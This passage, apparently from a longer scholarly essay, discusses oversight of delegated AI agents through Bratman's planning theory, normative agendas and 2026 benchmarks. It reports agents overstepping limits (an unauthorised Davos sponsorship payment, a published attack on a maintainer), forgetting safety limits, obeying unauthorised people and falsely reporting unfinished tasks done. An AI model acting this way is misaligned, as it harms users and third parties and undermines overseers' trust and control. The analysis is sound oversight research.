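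Heyneman intended to speak at Davos or meet people there. His plan was partial, as most plans are, and he left it to the agent to find out whom to approach and what to say. He neither intended nor foresaw becoming a sponsor, so he can't be said to have sponsored the event intentionally, even in the sense in which Bratman's runner intentionally wears down her sneakers, an effect she foresees but does not intend.

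What he authorised is less clear, because arranging meetings requires writing to people, and he could probably have expected some negotiation. Yao accepts that the wording of such a request can be read either way, but argues that a general request for access should not cover a five-figure payment. The agent never asked him about its subplan, which was to get him in by buying a sponsorship. He would have refused, since he did not have the money.

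A person who makes his own arrangements takes all his other plans into account. Heyneman's plans for his money would have ruled out the sponsorship before he compared it with other options. Bratman called this role of plans a "filter of admissibility". When Heyneman asked the machine for a place at Davos, he gave it one part of his plans without the others that limited it.

Yao does not count this as drift, because the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. Liability depends on how the agent was able to make the commitment. If its makers let it negotiate and agree to payments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation, they or the company that deployed it may be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly let it sign contracts without restriction, he would share the fault. His loss is harder to state, since the 4,000 euros got him into the event. Contract law determines whether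 he owed the organisers anything under the agreement.

Yao describes the fault as a failure of "interlocking subplans", which blurs the difference between subplans that mesh and subplans that someone has authorised. For Bratman, subplans mesh if people can carry them all out, and nobody has to approve each one. Jake can buy brushes without asking Sue. A richer man might have had 24,000 francs to spare, so that the sponsorship fitted with all his plans, and he could still complain that he had never agreed to it. Conversely, if a man gives an agent full use of his bank card and it spends his rent money, he has authorised the spending, but it does not mesh with his plans. Yao's demand that the user confirm serious commitments is sensible, but it rests more on authority than on Bratman's idea of mesh.

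### A court brief and a published attack

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the cases existed. Yao treats this as joint planning led by the AI. If the program presented the invented cases as real and gave no warning, its developer may share the liability. If the program came with a warning to check every citation and the lawyers didn't, they are mainly at fault.

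In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its proposed code was rejected. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work, but had not read the post before it was published. Yao divides the incident into stages. The operator's instructions began as joint planning, the agent moved toward drift when it wrote the attack, and publication raised the question of why nothing in the system required a person to review the post.

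### Meshing plans or good reasons

Both Bratman's theory and the tracking condition can explain what went wrong at Davos. Under the tracking condition, the agent failed to respond to a relevant reason, namely that Heyneman could not pay. Under Bratman's theory, the agent's subplan did not mesh with Heyneman's plans. The advantage of Bratman's theory is that these plans connect the agent to Heyneman in particular, even if good reasons are the same for everyone. A court that looks at plans also doesn't have to decide whether a Davos sponsorship is worth 24,000 francs.

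Like tracking, though, mesh can exist without control, as it may between the considerate man with the radio and his neighbour. Mesh also doesn't determine who has to give way. If Heyneman had found the money by cancelling a holiday, his plans and the agent's would have meshed, but only because he had changed his to suit the agent. Shapiro's extension handles this better because it requires the subordinate to fit his subplans to the orders. Applied to a machine, it requires the machine's steps to change when the person's plans change, which is the tracking condition with plans in place of reasons.

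An agent often needs to know a person's reasons as well, because it has to anticipate plans she hasn't made yet. Suppose Sue wants to paint the house because she can't stand its colour, and Jake buys the paint before they have discussed which to get. If he knows only that she wants to paint the house, he may choose a mildew-proof paint in the old colour. That choice doesn't conflict with any subplan of hers, since she has none about paint, but it defeats her purpose in painting.

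Meshing subplans also protect only the people who hold them. If the coding agent's operator had wanted to smear the maintainer, the post would have fitted his plans. Bratman accepts that people can share an intention to do something terrible. Mesh is therefore the better test of whether a user controlled a task she delegated, and at which step she lost control, provided the agent has to adapt to her. Whether a machine responds to good reasons is the better test of how it treats everybody else, and of what it does in situations nobody planned for.

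### What a log can show

Yao wants courts to reconstruct these events from the *interaction log*, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's messages and actions, its intermediate reasoning and any approvals. Such a log is good evidence of what the agent did and whether it asked first, but weaker evidence of what the user planned. Yao turns to logs partly because it is hard to prove what people intend by a vague instruction, yet recording the instruction does not make it clearer.

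Approvals are not much more reliable. Yao acknowledges that users may get so used to confirmation requests that they stop reading them. A click shows only that somebody pressed a button. If Heyneman had made the sponsorship part of his plan, he would have started to plan around it, for example by moving money to pay the bill. The evidence for that would be in his bank records and diary.

The agent's stated subgoals raise another problem, because the text in which an agent explains a step may not reveal what produced that step. Even if the text is accurate, a court can connect almost any step to a broad enough goal. Publicly shaming a maintainer might be a way to get him to accept the code, and the operator wanted the agent to contribute code. Under Yao's rule, the attack would then count as joint planning by unauthorised means, although Yao places the writing of it closer to drift. A court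 could reach either reading from the same log, depending on how broadly it describes what the operator wanted.

The company that may have to pay often also controls the log. Yao proposes that courts treat missing or selective records as evidence against whoever controlled them. This would discourage poor record-keeping, but even a complete and accurate log won't contain a budget the user never mentioned.

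## 1988 to 2026: machines with plans of their own and limits set in advance

Heyneman's agent did not have his other plans, so it could not check the Davos sponsorship against them. In 1988 Bratman helped to design a machine that checked new options against its own plans, though the aim then was to save computing time, not to protect a user.

### A filter and an override

His co-authors, David Israel and Martha Pollack, worked at the Artificial Intelligence Center of SRI International in California. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) started from a gap between two research traditions. AI researchers had written programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, while decision theorists had studied how to choose among given options. A working machine has to do both quickly, because the world may change while it is still calculating.

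Their machine stores beliefs, desires and the plans it has adopted, along with a library of recipes for action. One process looks for ways to complete its partial plans, and another proposes options when the machine's surroundings change. A *compatibility filter*, which implements Bratman's filter of admissibility, then checks each option against the existing plans. Options that fit go on to deliberation, where the machine weighs them against one another. The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, so it may have to be crude. For example, it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. A crude filter can be "leaky", letting through incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking options that would have been fine.

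A machine with only this filter would ignore important news that conflicted with its plans. The design therefore includes a *filter override*, a set of conditions under which an incompatible option still reaches deliberation. The override makes the machine reconsider its plan but doesn't itself change it.

Bratman and his co-authors illustrated the design with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a dead screen by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube along.

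| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | It turns the contrast up and saves a tube, so reconsidering was worthwhile |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | It repairs the tube, but working this out cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable, but likely to fail again soon | Yes | It replaces the tube as planned, and has wasted time |
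| A spare tube of another kind, worse than its own | No | It has saved time |
| A slightly better spare, when comparing them would be easy | No | It has missed a small gain |
| A slightly better spare, when comparing them would delay important work | No | It uses the worse tube but was right not to stop and think |

No setting of the override gets all six cases right. Rosie will waste more time if the designer makes it more ready to reconsider, and miss more opportunities if she makes it less ready. Bratman and colleagues also argued that a perfect override would be pointless, because a machine that deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change could skip the deliberation and make the change.

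### Simulations of changing one's mind

The 1988 paper left open what should trigger the override. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani reviews later attempts to answer this question. The best known used Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, so the agent has to decide whether to abandon the hole it is working on.

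Pollack and her colleague Ringuette had the override compare scores. The agent reconsiders if a new hole's score exceeds that of its present hole by some margin v. It can then deliberate using a fuller estimate, which divides a hole's score by the sum of the distance from the agent to the hole and twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed to fill it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 20 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 60 points. The hole is 4 steps away and needs two tiles, 3 and 5 steps from it, so its estimated value is 60/(4 + 6 + 10) = 3. A hole worth 90 appears 10 steps away, with tiles 10 and 15 steps from it. The 30-point difference triggers the override, but the new hole's value is only 90/(10 + 20 + 30) = 1.5, so the agent keeps its plan. Then a hole worth 70 appears 2 steps away, with both tiles next to it. Its value is 70/(2 + 2 + 2), or nearly 12,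 but the agent never considers it because the scores differ by only 10.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) instead had agents reconsider at fixed intervals. "Cautious" agents reconsidered at every tick of the clock, "bold" agents only after finishing what they had started, and others fell in between. Bold agents did best when the grid changed slowly, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. This supports Bratman's view that the right degree of stability depends on the circumstances. Cariani objects that the passage of time is not in itself a reason to reconsider, and proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is good enough in a respect the agent can check with almost no effort. Distance could be such a respect in the example, and the nearby hole would then prompt the agent to reconsider.

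### Software with beliefs, desires and intentions

Engineers also built practical systems on this pattern. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, named Bratman's theory as the inspiration for "belief-desire-intention" software. They argued that a program in a changing environment needs to store its intentions as well as its information and goals. A program that followed decision theory would recalculate everything after each change, while an ordinary program would run to the end whatever changed. Storing intentions lets a program reconsider after some changes but not all of them.

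Such a program runs in a loop. It lists its options based on recent events, selects some, adds them to its intentions, and carries out a step. It then takes in new events and drops whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

Their main example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to 70 or 80 of these programs at once, one for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind. A sequencing program chose the landing order and kept to it until all the aircraft had landed or it calculated that the next one could not arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its slot, the program kept the same order.

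People wrote the plans such programs used, and someone who disliked a plan could find it in the library and rewrite it before the program used it. In OASIS, the designers gave aircraft programs only the most fuel-efficient routes, so flying low at full speed to meet a landing time was never an option. The system also sent its instructions to human flow controllers.

### Why checking each step is not enough

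The AI agents of 2026 form their plans as they go, so nobody can inspect those plans in advance. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) describes these agents as revising their plans repeatedly and continuing until they judge the task complete.

Having a person approve each step instead would take too much time when an agent acts often. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If it handles 40 an hour for eight hours and she spends half a minute checking each, she will spend two hours and forty minutes a day checking, time in which she could answer much of the mail herself. If she looks only at summaries afterwards, she keeps the benefit of delegating but may discover a harmful pattern only after the harm is done.

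Human managers have the same problem with their staff, and they solve it by setting goals beforehand and assessing results afterwards. Baum and colleagues point out that this works partly because a human assistant learns much from training and colleagues. A manager can also ask whether the assistant understands why something matters, and correct a misunderstanding. An AI agent hasn't learned the job this way, and a conversation may not change how it behaves later. The leader therefore has to spell out in advance much that she could leave unsaid with a person.

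Baum and colleagues call this *anticipatory oversight*. They see it as a way to meet the tracking condition for reasons at the far end of the proximity scale, such as plans in Bratman's sense, values and the duties of a role. Anticipatory oversight supplements step-by-step checks and determines when they should happen.

### What a normative agenda contains

The leader writes down her limits and priorities in a *normative agenda*, which typically has four kinds of content:

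- *Purposes* state what the agent should pursue, and which purpose comes first if they conflict. Hers might be to keep her correspondence moving and protect her time for research.
- *Authorisation boundaries* state what it may and may not do. It may decline meetings, for example, but may not agree to spend money. A boundary of this kind would have stopped the Davos agent.
- *Considerations* are the values, commitments and norms it should weigh where no rule settles the matter, such as her duty to supervise her students.
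- *Escalation triggers* state when it must stop and ask her, for instance because the stakes are high, the case is new or its conduct has begun to drift.

Most of the agenda's contents are defaults that allow exceptions. For example, the agent may normally turn down unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all such exceptions beforehand, and the agenda is not meant to be a complete rulebook.

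Writing the agenda down doesn't make the agent follow it. Engineers can train the agent to respond to it and can also build barriers inside or around the agent, such as a block on certain tools. An agenda counts as oversight only if the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda changes.

### A week of declined meetings

Suppose the leader's agenda includes her research time and her appointments but not her students, and that in one week the agent receives 30 requests for meetings. It accepts 17 of the 20 from journalists and collaborators, who write well ahead, but only three of the 10 from students, who tend to write the day before. The seven students it turns away all asked for times that were already taken, so each refusal is defensible. But the leader is committed to supervising her students, and would be dismayed to learn that most of those who asked that week could not see her.

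The agent could do similar damage with confidential work, such as an unpublished manuscript. Each person it forwards the manuscript to may have asked for it and have a good use for it, but after half a dozen such messages, the manuscript has circulated far more widely than she would allow.

Baum and colleagues expect her to improve the agenda by repeating a cycle in which she *specifies* it, the agent *runs*, and she *inspects* what it did over a longer period, then revises the agenda. When she inspects the agent's work, she may discover a commitment she had never thought to write down, like the one to her students. She may also find cases where her instructions left the agent to choose between two considerations. Inspection also gives other people a chance to object. The cycles can be short or long. The agent might raise a doubtful step before taking it, while the leader reviews its work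 each week and rethinks the whole agenda when her job changes.

After the bad week, she could tell the agent to keep Tuesday afternoons free for students and to ask her before it turns away a third student in one week. She would then learn of the problem after only two students had lost their meetings. But she would not have known to ask for this without the bad week. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulation first, which would help if the simulated students also wrote late.

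### The agenda and Bratman's filter

Baum and colleagues take the idea of a plan from Bratman but do not compare their agenda with his 1988 design, which it closely resembles. Purposes give the agent problems to solve, as partial plans do in Bratman's design. Authorisation boundaries remove options before the agent weighs them, as the compatibility filter does, and considerations guide the choice among the remaining options. Escalation triggers resemble the override, except that they pass the question to a person instead of to the machine's own deliberation.

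The comparison helps explain why the students had trouble getting appointments. A diary works as a compatibility filter because existing appointments rule out later requests for the same time. This favours whoever asks first, and the students ask last. The filter worked correctly, neither allowing clashes nor refusing requests for free times. Either of two remedies from the planning theory would have helped. If the leader had already planned to see students on Tuesday afternoon, the filter would have kept journalists out of that time. An override could also have let a student's request reopen an appointment with a journalist.

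Triggers also raise the same design problem as Rosie's override, except that the limited resource is the leader's attention rather than computing time. If one item in ten triggers a question, an agent that handles 320 items a day will interrupt her 32 times. If almost no items do, the agent may commit her to something like the Davos sponsorship without asking.

The two designs differ most in whose limits they contain. Rosie's plans are its own, and it may drop them when it finds something better. The leader sets the other agent's limits, and they would not really be limits if the agent could set them aside whenever that seemed best. Bratman suggests that a planning machine could keep to its habits without exception, which suits a spending limit but not the considerations in an agenda, because the agent is supposed to weigh those case by case.

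Mistakes in the filter also have worse consequences. In the 1988 design, an option that the filter wrongly lets through still faces deliberation, so the mistake usually wastes only a little thought. If an agent's boundary fails to block an option, the agent may go on to sign a contract or publish a manuscript.

### Four places where it can fail

Baum and colleagues classify each failure by the stage of the cycle where it occurs, and use that stage to identify who must answer for it. The examples in the table are illustrations.

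| Failure | Example | Who must answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The leader leaves her students out of the agenda | The leader |
| Translation | She adds them, but the software reduces her instruction to a crude rule or never passes it to the running agent | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has received a clear ban on forwarding manuscripts and forwards one | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the record of the week, or nobody could make sense of it | The leader if she didn't look, the provider if the record was unreadable |

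This is more useful than asking in general whether the agent was under control, because each failure has a different remedy. The first two may be hard to tell apart, though. If the leader writes "give students priority where possible" and the agent still turns seven away, she may blame the software, while the provider may say her instruction was vague.

### Answering without being at fault

Harm may follow even if nobody fails at any stage. Suppose a confidential draft leaks through a chain of messages that nobody could have foreseen. On many accounts of responsibility, no one is responsible, since the leader neither controlled nor foresaw the leak. Baum and colleagues use Kiener's notion of *strict moral answerability* to argue that she must still answer for it.

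Being answerable in this sense means owing certain people an account of one's reasons. The student who couldn't get a meeting and the collaborator whose draft leaked may each demand one from the leader. She might *justify* what happened by showing that the agent was right to put other commitments first, or *excuse* it by admitting that the agenda was inadequate but showing that she could not reasonably have known. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither. Her answerability is *strict* because, like strict liability in law, it does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

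The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that nobody has this opportunity when harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The leader had no chance to stop that particular leak, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks. The reasons against leaking are also reasons to take precautions, so she could respond to them then.

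The reply works for types of harm that her role requires her to guard against. It explains why she is starting to answer the collaborator, not refusing to, when she says "I couldn't have known." But it doesn't show that she controlled the agent. People can owe an explanation for things they never controlled, as the head of a hospital may after a surgeon's mistake. Strict answerability therefore closes one kind of responsibility gap without establishing human control.

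The provider may have to answer for the same harm. Baum and colleagues hold that the leader and the provider can each be fully answerable, since more responsibility for one person does not mean less for the others. The two may also have different powers over the agent. Dias Ferreira distinguishes withdrawing an agent's authority to act for someone from shutting it down, and notes that a customer may be able to do the first and a vendor the second. Neither point settles who should pay compensation, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate question.

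### Luck and the appearance of control

Suppose two research leaders write the same agenda, which doesn't mention students. One leader's students happen to write early and all get their meetings, while the other's write late and don't. The leaders took equal care, but only one has unhappy students. This is a case of *moral luck*, in which chance affects how we judge people.

Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal moves such luck without removing it. Whether the agenda anticipated the cases that came up is now a matter of luck. They answer that the second leader's bad luck does not automatically put her at fault, because she may have a good excuse. This protects her from unfair blame, but she will still be asked to explain the harm, a burden the first leader escapes because no harm occurred in that case. Baum and colleagues regard some exposure to luck as part of having any role.

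A more practical objection is that the agenda may create only an illusion of control. An organisation can produce careful documents and regular inspection reports while its agents carry on as before. Baum and colleagues reply that a real agenda includes reasons, not just a flat list of boxes to tick, that real inspection covers whole patterns of conduct, and that the person in charge remains answerable either way. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion, but they think it makes it easier to recognise.

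The last of these replies doesn't help, because a leader who controls nothing would be just as answerable as one who controls a great deal. Their own definition gives a better test. If the leader changes the agenda and the agent's behaviour stays the same, she was not really in control, even if the paperwork is good. They also concede that the cycle takes a lot of time and attention, and that a person without support will fail at it even if the software is sound.

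### Do current agents keep to their limits?

Researchers have begun to measure this, with mixed results so far. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports 6,864 runs, covering 286 tasks, each tried with eight model settings and three kinds of agent software. When the researchers repeated 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, agents completed the task without exceeding their authority in 75.7 per cent of runs. The other runs include some in which the agent stayed within its authority but didn't finish, so agents exceeded their authority in fewer than a quarter of runs, as judged by another AI model.

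Agents can also stop following limits as a task goes on. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes agents that return to an interrupted task and no longer observe a safety limit from earlier in the work, although nobody has tried to mislead them. The failure appeared in all seven models tested and reached 11.5 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which now has successors.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) identifies one way this can happen. On long tasks, software condenses the record of earlier work, and the operator's limits can drop out of the summary. The experiments suggest that the danger comes from omitting the limits, not from shortening the record itself. The paper recommends that the software permanently store what the agent is authorised to do, what it must not do, when it must stop and when it must ask, however much it condenses the rest. That list covers much of a normative agenda.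 It also applies Bratman's point about stability very literally, since a plan can't filter options once the machine has lost it.

Agents also fail in ways other than forgetting limits. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which researchers attacked working agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. Such false reports would undermine inspection as well as compliance. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should wait to deploy agents for high-risk uses if those agents cannot yet meet the conditions for effective oversight.

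*ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) comes close to testing the tracking condition. It tests agents that try to break into a client's computers, with permission, to find weaknesses. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent can reach its goal only by going beyond the systems the client has agreed to. Each task has two versions, which are identical except that only one states the limit. The version without the limit shows whether the agent can reach the goal, and the other shows whether the limit stops it. A difference in behaviour between the two is therefore good evidence that the agent is responding to the limit.

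An agent could pass this test and still fail the research leader's students, because refusing any one student doesn't break a limit. To test for that, researchers would have to score a whole week of decisions together. They could give an agent the same 30 requests in the same order twice, once with a commitment to students in its agenda and once without, and count how many students get a meeting each time.
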